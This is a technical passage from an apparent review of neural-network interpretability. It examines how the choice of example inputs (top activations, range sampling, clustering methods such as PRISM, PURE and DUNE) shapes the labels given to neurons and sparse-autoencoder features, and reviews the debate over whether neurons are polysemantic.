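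Another reply is that some features are specific to one kind of text. If a feature detects shell commands, failing to find its pattern in novels is not evidence against the label. van der Ben and colleagues allow for this when they interpret shifts in label scores, though they also found instability between two collections of general web text. Such cases are hard to recognize in BERT because each neuron has some value for every sentence. Every corpus therefore has ten sentences with the highest values, even if the neuron's subject never comes up in it.

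A lack of sentences about music in Wikipedia is unlikely to explain the results for neuron 221. Wikipedia has plenty of them, and annotators reported music as a pattern in some of the sets of sentences taken from it. If the neuron detected song titles in general, sentences about music should have ranked above those about dated events. The neuron may instead be polysemantic, in which case "song titles" would be an incomplete description rather than simply a wrong one.

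### From BERT to later models

The BERT results may not fully apply to newer work. The researchers represented each sentence by a single vector from the final layer, which does not show annotators which word mattered. They examined layers 2 and 7 only informally, and left other models and token-level vectors to future studies. An SAE feature may also be inactive throughout a corpus, in which case there are no exemplars to form a misleading pattern.

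Later evidence, including Karne's test of SAE labels on Serbian text, supports the same conclusion. But that test did not measure how many patterns a typical SAE feature shows across datasets, so the figure of 2.5 patterns per neuron may not hold for SAEs.

The issue came up again in November 2026, after the company Goodfire argued in two posts that neurons are more interpretable than researchers had assumed. In reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argued that the value of such a result depends on the prompts and documents used to produce it. Interpretability is supposed to help people anticipate unseen behavior, so an explanation should make correct predictions in unfamiliar situations. At a minimum, it should tell a reader more about what the model will do than the prompt does. The post suggests testing neuron labels on gibberish, jailbreaks,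 system prompts, strings known to make models misbehave, and sequences whose rule the model has to work out from the prompt.

The post reports no experiments, but the BERT study offers some support for the post's title. Its annotators agreed on a pattern in 42 of the 46 sets of top sentences from Quora and Wikipedia, but in only 5 of the 12 sets from novels.

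## Sampling across the range of activation

A second dataset can expose a label that describes only the top examples from the first, but so can examples further down the first dataset's ranking. Bolukbasi and colleagues found BERT's few global trends by comparing five levels of activation, not by reading the top ten sentences. Range sampling makes that comparison part of labeling by giving the explainer examples with moderate and weak activations before it writes a label.

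The simplest alternative to taking the top k inputs is to draw at random from all the inputs on which the feature fires. Researchers can also sort those inputs by activation, split them into groups of equal size, such as quartiles or deciles, and draw the same number from each group. Or they can do the same with bins that each cover an equal range of activation values, though the highest bin may hold only a few inputs because very strong activations are usually rare.

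### Twenty exemplars, five ways

Suppose a feature fires on 1,000 of the 100,000 excerpts in a probing dataset. Of these, 100 are about concept A and have activations from 8 to 10. Another 600 are about an unrelated concept B and have activations from 3 to 6. The other 300 have nothing obvious in common and have activations of 2 or less. The table shows how many excerpts of each kind an explainer would see, on average, in a set of twenty.

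| How researchers choose the twenty | Concept A | Concept B | Miscellany | Inactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest activations | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random activating excerpts | 2 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Five from each rank quartile | 2 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Five from each of four equal-width bins | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Random excerpts from the whole dataset | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 19.8 |

An explainer that saw the top twenty excerpts would label the feature as concept A, which would be wrong for nine in ten of the excerpts that activate it. Random excerpts from the whole dataset are hardly any use, because a sample of twenty contains an average of only 0.2 that activate the feature, and 82% of such samples contain none.

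The strongest quartile contains all 100 excerpts on A and 150 on B, so five draws from it give two of A and three of B on average. The next quartile is all B, the third is mostly B, and the weakest is all miscellany. The average totals match those of a random draw because the quartiles are equal in size and contribute the same number of excerpts. However, a random draw of twenty activating excerpts misses concept A altogether about 12% of the time, while a draw by quartiles misses it about 8% of the time. Two draws from each decile would never miss it, because the top decile is exactly the 100 excerpts on A.

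With equal-width bins, each 2.5 wide here, the top bin holds only A, the middle two only B, and the lowest only miscellany. Concept A gets five exemplars instead of two, although it is no more common than before. The drawback is that a single outlier can put nearly every excerpt in the same bin. If one more excerpt had an activation of 100, each bin would be 25 wide and the lowest would contain all the other 1,000 excerpts. The researchers would get five exemplars from that bin, one from the top bin and none from the middle two. Such outliers occur. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* studies the unusually large values that language models produce in a few dimensions and at a few token positions.

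Researchers can also combine top examples with range sampling. In the worked example, ten top examples plus five from each quartile would give about twelve excerpts on A, twelve on B and six miscellaneous ones. The explainer would have plenty of evidence for both concepts, but it would still have to describe both with one label unless the researchers first grouped the excerpts by content.

How much of the sample each concept should get depends on what the label is for. If the label should predict whether an arbitrary excerpt activates the feature, every activating excerpt counts equally and B should dominate. If it should explain the feature's influence on the model, strong activations deserve more weight. An SAE feature contributes to the reconstruction in proportion to its activation, so total activation is a rough measure of influence. With mean activations of 9, 4.5 and 1, the totals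 are:

- Concept A: 100 × 9 = 900
- Concept B: 600 × 4.5 = 2,700
- Miscellany: 300 × 1 = 300

Concept B accounts for 69% of the total activation, concept A for 23% and miscellaneous excerpts for 8%. By this measure, the top twenty excerpts leave out the most influential concept. But random and quartile sampling make 30% of the sample miscellaneous, well above the 8% share of activation, and an explainer may then write a label vague enough to cover everything. A researcher could instead draw excerpts with probability proportional to their activation. A sample of twenty would then contain about five excerpts on A, fourteen on B and one or two miscellaneous ones.

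The choice of rule matters less for rare features. If a feature fires on only forty excerpts, any rule that selects forty activating excerpts will select the same ones. Paulo and colleagues labeled features from an SAE with about 131,000 features per layer, and 30% of its features fired no more than 200 times in 10 million tokens.

### How sampling changes the label

Paulo and colleagues compared three of these rules on more than 500 SAE features from Gemma 2 9B. Llama 3.1 70B wrote one label for each feature from forty top examples, one from forty random activating examples, and one from forty examples spread over the quantiles of activation. The researchers tested the labels on 100 activating snippets, ten from each decile, and 100 non-activating ones.

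They used two scores in addition to detection. For the *fuzzing score*, a model sees snippets with some tokens highlighted and uses the label to judge whether the feature really fires on those tokens. For the *embedding score*, a small model turns the label and the snippets into vectors, and the score measures how well similarity to the label separates activating snippets from the rest. The median scores were:

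| Source of the forty exemplars | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top activations | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random activating examples | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Quantiles | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| None (a random label) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Range sampling does slightly better on two of the three scores. Increasing the number of exemplars from 10 to 40 raised the median fuzzing score by 0.03, from 0.73 to 0.76, and replacing an 8-billion-parameter explainer with the 70-billion-parameter one raised it by 0.06. Scores vary far more between features than between sampling rules. Even under the best rule, the middle half of the features ranged from 0.69 to 0.87 on fuzzing.

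The test favors range sampling, since only a tenth of the activating snippets came from the top decile. Paulo and colleagues point out that the advantage would not appear if they scored labels only on the strongest activations, as many earlier evaluations did. Labels based on top examples worked better for ruling out snippets on which the feature didn't fire, but they matched fewer of the weaker activations, a difference hidden by the medians. Labels based on the whole range also got worse in the lower deciles, though more slowly.

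The embedding score favors top examples, and the researchers do not explain why. One plausible reason is that labels from top examples are more concise and specific. A label that names one subject is likely to resemble a text on that subject more than a label listing several grammatical possibilities does.

The top examples for one feature were about buffers, including buffer zones between countries, chemical buffers and buffers in computer memory. The explainer labeled the feature "something that separates, shields, or protects one thing from another". Random activating examples also included "buffet", "rebuffs", the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon and the television character Buffy. The label based on these covered separation as well as "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", and it scored 0.95 on fuzzing and 0.93 on detection, compared with 0.80 and 0.74 for the narrower label. Both labels omit the simplest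 pattern, which is that nearly all the examples contain the letters "buff". The letters don't fully explain the feature, since one example contains "cushion" instead, but range sampling gave the explainer evidence of the pattern that it didn't use.

For the second feature, top examples led to a label about food, leftovers and eating, which scored 0.89 on both fuzzing and detection. Random activating examples led to a label about tokens near "prepositions, articles, and words that signal possession or quantity", which scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, barely better than chance. The food label's high score covers snippets from all ten deciles, so the feature must respond to food well below the top of its range. The random examples probably contained the food pattern too, but too faintly for the explainer to identify it.

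Including activation values in the explainer's prompt hardly helped, although the explainer could in principle use them to give weak exemplars less weight. When Paulo and colleagues removed the values, the median fuzzing and detection scores each fell by 0.01.

### Checking a label further down

Researchers can also check how far down the activation range an existing label holds. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic did this for their Arabic feature by computing the share of Arabic text at each activation level. They also plotted the distribution with each activation weighted by its size, because they reasoned that stronger activations affect the model more. This weighting made the weak activations on non-Arabic text count for much less.

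That check relied on a formula for recognizing Arabic text, and most concepts have no such formula. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, also at Anthropic, instead used Claude 3 Opus to check SAE features from Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Opus read passages that activated a feature at different strengths and rated how well each matched the feature's label, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clear match). Passages with strong activations mostly got the highest rating, and the match became looser as the activation fell.

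A label's match rate can fall at lower activations because the label misses a second concept or because the feature is noisy there. In the worked example, a label for concept A would match every excerpt with an activation above 8 and none below 6. Excerpts between 3 and 6 would contain a second concept, while those below 2 would be unrelated text. The ratings would be equally low in both ranges, so a researcher would have to read the excerpts to know whether the label needed a second clause.

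These checks also start only from inputs on which the feature fires, so they can't measure its sensitivity.

### A separate label for each range

Researchers can write separate labels for different ranges of activation instead of one label for all of them. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) did this for image models in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*. Their method uses a dataset in which people have outlined and named the contents of every image. It compares those outlines with everything the neuron responds to in a given range, rather than with selected exemplars.

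The method extends two earlier ones. Network Dissection finds the named concept whose outlines overlap most with the places where a neuron is most active, usually the top 0.5% of its activations. Compositional Explanations, by Mu and Andreas, allows formulas such as "(chair AND table) OR kitchen". La Rosa and colleagues kept the formulas but applied them to the full range of activation, in three steps:

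1. They collected all of a neuron's nonzero activations over the dataset and used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to divide them into five groups of similar values.
2. They took the lowest and highest activation in each group, τ₁ and τ₂, as the limits of a range.
3. For each range, they searched for the formula L, with up to three concepts, that best matched the places where the neuron's activation lay between τ₁ and τ₂.

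If M(x) is the set of those places in image x and S(x, L) is the set of places that satisfy the formula, the measure of a match is the intersection over union:

IoU = Σₓ |M(x) ∩ S(x, L)| / Σₓ |M(x) ∪ S(x, L)|

If the neuron is active in this range at 100 pixels of a single image, the formula covers 200 pixels, and 60 pixels are in both, the IoU is 60/240, or 0.25.

The researchers chose clustering over percentiles because a percentile boundary can split activations that belong to one concept. In the worked example, quartiles split concept B across three groups. Clustering also has limits, because the labels depend on where the algorithm draws its boundaries. When the researchers used more than five groups, most of the extra groups repeated existing labels.

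Searching for formulas at first took more than an hour per neuron for a single range. La Rosa and colleagues cut this to less than two minutes by first computing an optimistic estimate of each formula's IoU from the size and position of the outlines. If the estimate was below the best score so far, they skipped the formula. The average number of formulas they had to check in full fell from 39,656 to 129.

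In the last layer of ResNet18, an image classifier, the weakest range of activations got an uninformative label for 93% of neurons, compared with 37% for the second-weakest range and 1% for the middle one. These labels were mostly combinations of colors, such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey", and the same few recurred for many neurons. The method gave such labels to every range in untrained networks, so the researchers call them default labels and treat the activations that produce them as unspecialized. In a DenseNet layer where activations could also be negative, the default labels were concentrated in the middle range, around zero. Activations are therefore uninformative because they are close to zero, not because they rank low.

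Above the weakest activation ranges, some neurons responded to one subject in increasingly specific forms. Neuron 455 responded to streets in several ranges, with more specific surroundings at higher activations. A label based on its top examples would be too narrow but would still concern the right subject. Neuron 368 responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges, so its top examples would not show what it responds to at lower activations.

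Many more neurons appeared polysemantic when the sample covered all five ranges. Mu and Andreas had considered only the highest activations and found unrelated concepts in the labels of 31% of neurons. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 neurons by hand over all five ranges and judged about 85% to be polysemantic. They warn that the judgment is subjective and the numbers are only indicative.

Part of the increase follows from the counting rule. A neuron now counts as polysemantic unless the concepts in all its ranges are related, so each additional range makes that classification more likely. If every range had an independent 31% chance of an incoherent label, the share of neurons with at least one would be 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (La Rosa, 2024) excludes default labels from the count. That leaves fewer than four ranges for the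 average neuron, and the same calculation gives about three quarters. This is only a rough comparison because a neuron's ranges are not independent, but it suggests that a figure like 85% could arise even if the lower ranges were as coherent as the top one.

The labels also fit loosely in every range. The mean IoU was 0.09 for the strongest activations and 0.27 for the weakest, where almost all the labels were defaults. The least informative labels scored highest because colors like black and gray cover a large part of most images. A researcher who ranked labels by IoU alone would conclude the weakest activations were the best understood.

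### Whether weak activations matter

Range sampling lets a label account for weak activations, which is worthwhile only if the model uses them. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, Goodfire, November 2026) suggests that it mostly does not. The study examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts language model, which sends each token through only a few of its many small subnetworks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9%.

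One study concludes that neurons exert most of their influence at the extremes, above the 97th percentile of activation and below the 3rd. The study is a companion to an October essay by Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. It fits with earlier evidence from Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), who found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis for describing a model's features as SAEs are.

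The percentage depends on the model and on which neurons are counted. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applies the same test to 23 open models, with the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss. Goodfire kept the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons for each token and layer, but left the shared expert, which processes every token, untouched. Counting that expert too, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. If all the neurons were ranked together, 12% would be enough.

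Models without experts needed a larger share of their neurons. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons on each token, and the largest needed 21.5%. The number needed still rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because larger models have many more neurons. By these figures, most activations are dispensable, but the share that matters can be several times larger than Goodfire's headline suggests.

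La Rosa's vision results seem to suggest the opposite. He masked one range of activations at a time in the last layer before the classifier and counted how many of the network's predictions changed. Masking the top 0.5%, the part that earlier methods label, changed 12.9% of predictions. Masking the weakest of the five ranges changed 9.7%, and masking any of the others changed between 11.6% and 13.8%. La Rosa concludes that the network doesn't rely only on its highest activations, and that there is no good reason for explanation methods to ignore the rest.

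The two experiments define "weak" differently, so they don't contradict each other. Goodfire compared different neurons on the same token, while La Rosa divided each neuron's own activations into ranges. An activation of 4.5 might be moderate for a particular neuron. Goodfire's test would keep it on a token where few other neurons rise above 3, because it would be among the strongest there, but would remove it on a token where hundreds reach 10. The test therefore doesn't remove the lower part of every neuron's range, which is the part that range sampling adds to the exemplars.

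The outcomes also differ. Loss is averaged over all the test text, so a small rise can hide large effects on a few inputs. This adds to the concern in testingthewaters that such results depend on the text researchers choose. La Rosa counted changed predictions. A prediction can change after a tiny shift if two classes were almost tied, or stay the same despite a large shift. A 2.9% rise in loss therefore can't be compared directly with a 12.9% rate of changed predictions.

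La Rosa also did not remove equal amounts from each range. The lower ranges probably contain far more activations than the top 0.5%, so a similar total effect would mean each weak activation matters less. In the worked example, concept B has three times the total activation of A even though its typical activation is half as strong. Oikarinen and Weng's experiment on ResNet-50 is also consistent with both sides, because the top images had far more than their share of a neuron's effect, but 99.7% of it came from other images.

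Architecture may also explain some of the difference. ResNet18, the main network in La Rosa's study, averages each channel over the whole image before it classifies. On a grid of 49 positions, an activation of 0.2 at every position contributes as much as an activation of 9.8 at one position. Weak activations over a large background can therefore determine the predicted class when the scores are close. The neurons in Goodfire's test act on one token at a time and have no such averaging step. A fairer comparison would take one feature in one model, switch it off on equal numbers of inputs from each part of its activation range, and measure the change in the output per input.

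Goodfire's tests of its labels concentrate on strong activations. Given a label, a model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, but the comparison was with random text. Another test replaced a neuron's activations with token-by-token predictions based on its label. In the neuron's high-activation range, this reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off. Tigges and colleagues say that stronger activations matter more to the model and are easier to describe precisely, so they don't claim that the labels describe weak activations.

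Even if all the important activations lie in the top 3%, the top k are still a poor sample of them. Over 10 million tokens, the top 3% of a neuron's activations comprises 300,000 activations, and the top twenty are less than 0.01% of those. The feature in the worked example fires on only 1% of excerpts, so a cutoff at the 97th percentile would keep all of its activations, including those for concept B, which the top twenty miss.

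## Grouping examples when a feature has several meanings

A single label can miss one of a feature's meanings because the selection rule left it out of the exemplars, as the top twenty excerpts leave out concept B in the worked example. Range sampling can bring that meaning into the exemplar set, but an explainer may still omit a meaning that the exemplars contain, as MILAN did when it left cupcakes out of its label for a neuron that responds to both cupcakes and dog faces. An explainer can also merge two meanings into one vague phrase, such as "soft, round things", which would fit cushions as well as dogs and cupcakes.

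More varied examples are less likely to omit a meaning, but they give the explainer more meanings to merge into one label. This may be why random examples of Paulo and colleagues' food feature led to such a vague label. Sorting the examples into groups and labeling each group separately makes merging less likely, but it can't recover a meaning that none of the examples contain.

### Grouping excerpts by similarity

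In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) automate this for language models. One of their examples is a neuron in GPT-2 XL that OpenAI had listed as possibly monosemantic. PRISM gave it separate labels for quantities and time periods, for personal experiences and opinions, and for indefinite articles before nouns.

The researchers ran each model on web text in excerpts of 512 tokens and averaged the feature's activation over each excerpt. They then took three steps:

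1. **Sampling.** They selected 1,000 excerpts, evenly spaced by rank through the top 1% of activations. If x_q is the excerpt at quantile q, the sample is T = { x_q : q = 0.99000, 0.99001, …, 0.99999 }.
2. **Clustering.** A sentence encoder turned each excerpt x into a vector e(x), so that similar texts got similar vectors. The k-means algorithm then divided the excerpts into five clusters C₁, …, C₅, keeping the total squared distance to the cluster means μⱼ small: Σⱼ Σ_{x∈Cⱼ} ‖e(x) − μⱼ‖².
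3. **Labeling.** Gemini 1.5 Pro read the 20 excerpts with the highest activations in each cluster, with brackets around the most active tokens, and wrote one label per cluster.

The last step is ordinary labeling from top examples, applied to each cluster separately. A meaning with moderate activations can still get a label if its excerpts form their own cluster, because they are no longer ranked against stronger excerpts about something else. The procedure takes about nine minutes per feature on one GPU. At that rate, labeling all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL would take more than five years.

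As with MILAN's threshold, the sample covers less of a feature's behavior the more often the feature fires. In the worked example, it would cover everything that activates the feature, but for a neuron that fires on many more excerpts, it would miss any meaning whose activations never reach the 99th percentile.

The number of clusters is fixed at five, so a neuron with one meaning gets five labels and a neuron with seven meanings gets at most five. Rare meanings are especially easy to lose. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second meaning, tornadoes. If tornadoes came up in only 10 of the 1,000 excerpts, k-means might well divide the Colorado excerpts by subject into five clusters and put the tornado excerpts in with them. The explainer would then see a tornado excerpt only if it ranked among the 20 strongest in its cluster.

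Kopf and colleagues use repeated labels as a sign that a neuron has one meaning. They turn the five labels into vectors s₁, …, s₅ and average the cosine similarity over the ten pairs:

P = (1/10) Σ_{i<j} cos(sᵢ, sⱼ)

A high average suggests one meaning, and a low average suggests several. For one feature, nearly every label mentioned units of time. For another, the labels ranged from special occasions to US presidents. One of the researchers also labeled the clusters of six features without seeing Gemini's labels and rated how varied the meanings were. These ratings correlated highly with the automatic measure, but the test was small, with only six features and one rater.

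The average is also low when the labels are bad. In Llama 3.1 8B, the five labels for a neuron were often hardly more alike than labels from different neurons. Those neurons may have many meanings, or the labels may not describe them.

### Testing the cluster labels

To test a label, the researchers had Gemini write ten texts about the concept it named. They compared the feature's activations on these texts (the set A₁) with its activations on 1,000 random texts (A₀):

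AUC = (1 / (|A₀| |A₁|)) Σ_{a∈A₀} Σ_{b∈A₁} 1[a < b]

The indicator 1[a < b] is 1 if a is less than b and 0 otherwise. The AUC is the share of pairs in which the text written from the label activates the feature more strongly, and 0.5 means the label makes no difference. The table gives averages over about 60 features per model. The single labels for GPT-2 XL come from Bills and colleagues, and the other single labels come from a method that also uses a feature's effect on the output.

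| Features | PRISM, best of five labels | PRISM, average label | Earlier single label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 SAE features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

Taking the best of five labels raises the score even if the labels have nothing to do with the neuron. When the researchers gave GPT-2 XL neurons labels that belonged to other neurons, the best of five scored 0.65 on average, while the average label scored 0.52. PRISM's best-of-five score of 0.85 is still well above 0.65, so at least one of its labels usually describes the neuron, but the average PRISM label is no better than the old single label.

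If a neuron had five meanings, all five labels should score well. Judging from the table, the four labels below the best one have an average score of 0.60 for GPT-2 XL and 0.47 for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.49 for labels from other neurons. The extra labels for GPT-2 XL seem to describe something real, while those for Llama 3.1 8B do no better than chance. For SAE features, there is no sign that five labels are better than one.

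The researchers also repeated the procedure on each quarter of GPT-2 XL's activation range. The best of five labels scored 0.85 for the strongest quarter, 0.74 for both middle quarters and 0.69 for the weakest, which is close to the score for labels from other neurons. The test would penalize even a correct label for the weakest quarter, because the texts Gemini writes from it should also barely activate the neuron and would rank below most of the random texts. The low score therefore doesn't show that weak activations have no pattern to describe.

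### Grouping by what drives the activation

Grouping excerpts by how similar they look may not group them by why they activate a neuron. A neuron that responds to the word "to" might get separate clusters for finance, sports and cooking, because the encoder compares whole excerpts, not just the words that activate the neuron. The brackets could help the explainer notice the shared word, but PRISM's prompt includes an instruction not to list the highlighted words.

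Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, group images by the lower-level units that activate the neuron. They assume that a polysemantic neuron is a point where several circuits meet, with each circuit detecting one thing. One of their neurons responds to mazes and to hairy dogs. Suppose that neuron simply added up the activations of four units in the layer below:

| Unit in the layer below | Dog photo | Maze photo |
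|---|---|---|
| Fur | 4 | 0 |
| Snout | 4 | 0 |
| Parallel lines | 0 | 5 |
| Right angles | 1 | 4 |
| **Neuron's activation** | **9** | **9** |

The activation is 9 for both photos, so it can't distinguish them, but the columns above it are very different. PURE computes a column like this for each image. The contribution of lower unit i to neuron k is

Rᵢ = Aᵢ · ∂Aₖ/∂Aᵢ

where Aᵢ and Aₖ are their activations and the derivative measures how much a small change in unit i would change the neuron. This is a simple form of relevance propagation, which traces an activation back through the network.

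The researchers applied PURE to neurons in the next-to-last layer of three ResNet image classifiers. For each neuron, they took the 100 ImageNet images with the highest activations, computed the contributions and used k-means to divide the images into two groups. The center of each group defines a "virtual neuron", and a new image belongs to the one with the nearest center. PURE split one neuron's images into lipstick and boars. A subtler split separated white spots on dark round objects from white spots on bird wings.

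An earlier method grouped images by the activations of the whole layer, which depend on everything in the picture. For a neuron that responds to vegetation on the horizon, this method could separate images with boats from images with airplanes, although the neuron responds to neither. The contributions that PURE uses are largely unaffected by such objects, because the objects don't help activate the neuron.

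To compare the two methods, Dreyer and colleagues cropped each image to the part that activated the neuron and used another vision model, CLIP, to measure how different the crops looked. They compared the average distance between crops in the same group with that between crops in different groups. PURE's groups were more distinct than those of the earlier method, and nearly as distinct as groups that a third model, DINOv2, formed from the crops themselves. The result also held for three, four and five groups.

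This evaluation credits PURE for separating examples with different causes only if the examples also look different. If a neuron detected similar-looking dogs through two separate circuits, PURE could separate them correctly, but the CLIP evaluation would count the split as a failure. The researchers acknowledge that they treated models like CLIP as ideal judges of what people can interpret, and they call for tests with human feedback. PURE also divides a neuron into as many groups as the user requests, even if the neuron has only one meaning.

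### Splitting a neuron without changing the network

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) turns the groups into actual units. For each of the image patches that activate a neuron most strongly, it multiplies the lower-layer activations **q** by the neuron's weights **W** to get their exact contributions, **c** = **W** ⊙ **q**. It scales every **c** to the same length so that only the pattern of contributions matters. The HDBSCAN algorithm then clusters these vectors into dense groups and leaves out ambiguous patches. It determines the number of groups from the data, although its settings affect how finely it divides the patches.

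DUNE then replaces the neuron with one subunit per group and divides the original weights among them. If a lower unit contributes mainly to one group, the corresponding subunit gets its whole weight. If no group clearly stands out, the subunits share the weight equally. The weights always satisfy

Σ_c **w**^(c) = **W**

so the subunits add up to the original neuron's value before any nonlinearity, and the network's output does not change. In the example, a dog subunit would take the weights for fur and snouts, and a maze subunit those for lines and angles. The dog photo would give them 8 and 1, and the maze photo 0 and 9. Both pairs still add up to 9.

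The researchers tested DUNE on the last layer of DINOv2 against methods that approximate the layer with a new set of units, eight times as large as the original. In the table, *coherence* measures how similar a unit's top 100 images are in DINOv2's representation. *Prediction* is the correlation, times 100, between a unit's activations on held-out images and the activations predicted from a single concept. *Accuracy* is the percentage of images classified correctly using the reconstructed layer.

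| Method | Coherence | Prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3 |
| Standard SAE | 19.3 | 10.8 | 77.6 |
| Archetypal SAE | 51.6 | 33.0 | 81.3 |
| Matching Pursuit SAE | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9 |
| Semi-NMF (a matrix factorization) | 51.2 | 25.7 | 78.3 |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3 |

DUNE has the highest scores for coherence and prediction and loses no accuracy. The prediction score is the harder test because it covers all held-out images, including those with weak activations. But a correlation of 0.34 is still low. Even after the split, one concept accounts for only about 12% of the variance in a typical subunit's activation.

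The ranking also depends on the measure. When three vision-language models compared grids of top images, they chose Semi-NMF's units in 78% of comparisons and DUNE's in 67%. On a different vision model, DUNE came first with 79%.

Bağcı and colleagues also tested whether the subunits affect output in the expected way. In a model that writes image captions, they suppressed the subunits that most supported a "yes" to a question such as "Is there a cake in the image?" This removed the target object from the captions and preserved more of the other objects than suppressing the original neurons or SAE features did.

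Like labeling from top examples, DUNE misses any meaning absent from the strongest patches. It also splits each neuron independently, so several neurons may have subunits for the same concept.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) proposes that, in language models, each cluster of a neuron's strong activations has its own small set of other neurons that fire at the same time. If so, later layers could use those other neurons to tell the first neuron's meanings apart. This is still a hypothesis, and the paper notes that patterns involving many neurons would be much harder to interpret.

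### Are the meanings really unrelated?

All these methods treat a neuron with several groups of inputs as a mixture to take apart. Cammarata, who helped write *Zoom In*, argued in October 2026 that most such mixtures aren't arbitrary. His essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, gives rough figures from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B. They count neuron "poles", meaning that a neuron's positive and negative activations count separately:

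- About 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots.
- About 7% have two related jobs.
- About 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

His explanation is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gains new uses during training, each building on an earlier one. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but someone who saw only the first and last uses would probably call the neuron polysemantic.

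Cammarata also rejects the best-known evidence for superposition in vision models. *Zoom In* described a circuit in which a car feature appeared to spread across several dog neurons, supposedly so that later neurons could recover it. He now says no later neuron uses that combination. He attributes the messy late layers of InceptionV1 to its architecture, and reports that an improved version has a last layer in which 99% to 100% of neurons are easy to interpret. When he trained smaller versions, their neurons covered broader categories, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car.

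The figures for Qwen3-32B depend on how far down the activation range one looks, as the essay acknowledges. A neuron for Donald Trump also activates weakly on MAGA hats and people connected to him, and a neuron for the *Titanic* activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines. One could count each neuron as having one meaning or several, and Cammarata doesn't think a single score matters much. He reports that about 97% of neurons in small samples he examined more closely were not arbitrary mixtures, judging by their strong activations. Including weaker activations also made many more neurons look polysemantic in La Rosa and colleagues' earlier vision study.

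The way researchers display exemplars can also make one meaning look like several. Some apparently unrelated uses of the *Titanic* neuron turned out to come just before the word "boat". Cammarata's tool didn't show the connection because it determined the context only from the preceding text.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a similar case by studying outputs. A neuron in Llama 3.1 8B pushes the model toward "John" both in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Grouping inputs by subject would separate these two prompts, although the neuron has the same effect on both. Its published label, based on when it activates, doesn't mention John. They also report that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the output at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.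 This doesn't rule out neurons that add only one concept at a time but mean different things on different inputs.

Tigges and colleagues group a neuron's activations by both the neurons that drive it and the neurons that use its output. Most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had a single group, or one group with far more causal importance than the rest. They concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

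Substantial evidence points the other way. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, every serious attempt to interpret neurons in realistic image or text models had found polysemantic ones. It cites a study of a small language model whose neurons responded to an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns, as well as the low scores of GPT-4's labels for GPT-2's neurons. Cammarata, who started that labeling project, attributes the difference to better tools and newer models. A low score for a single label doesn't show whether a neuron has several clear meanings or none, because both kinds of neuron would score badly.

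The newer figures also need independent checks. Raters who look for a connection between two uses can often find one, so the checks should measure how often raters connect uses taken from two different neurons. inneratom-ai plans a labeling study to test the 90% estimate but has not yet published it.

inneratom-ai has published a related warning about grouping. In mixture-of-experts models, neurons look unusually selective on the tokens that the router sends to their expert. But in two such models, the neurons looked almost as selective when inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with k-means instead, so much of the apparent selectivity came from sorting the inputs. This doesn't directly undermine the estimate for Qwen3-32B, which has no router, and inneratom-ai has not run the check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied.

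In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects models to compress many features into the residual stream, the shared vector that every layer reads from and adds to, but not into the neurons. She argues this partly on the grounds that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If she is right, neurons could have roughly one meaning each, but researchers would still need something like a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to separate the features mixed in arbitrary directions of the residual stream.

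Whether the meanings share a history matters less for labeling. A label like "the letters *iy*" would not lead readers to expect the neuron to fire on "do it yourself", even though one use grew out of the other. A useful description would have to mention both, and the explainer can do that only if the exemplars include both. Adding "diy" to the exemplars would help the explainer connect the two.

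## Choosing examples by their relevance to the output

PURE traces a neuron's activation back to the lower units that caused it. Researchers can also trace backward from the model's output to the neuron to score how much its firing contributed to that output. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues proposed ranking inputs by this score in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*. They call this method *Relevance Maximization* and offer it as a complement to ranking by activation.

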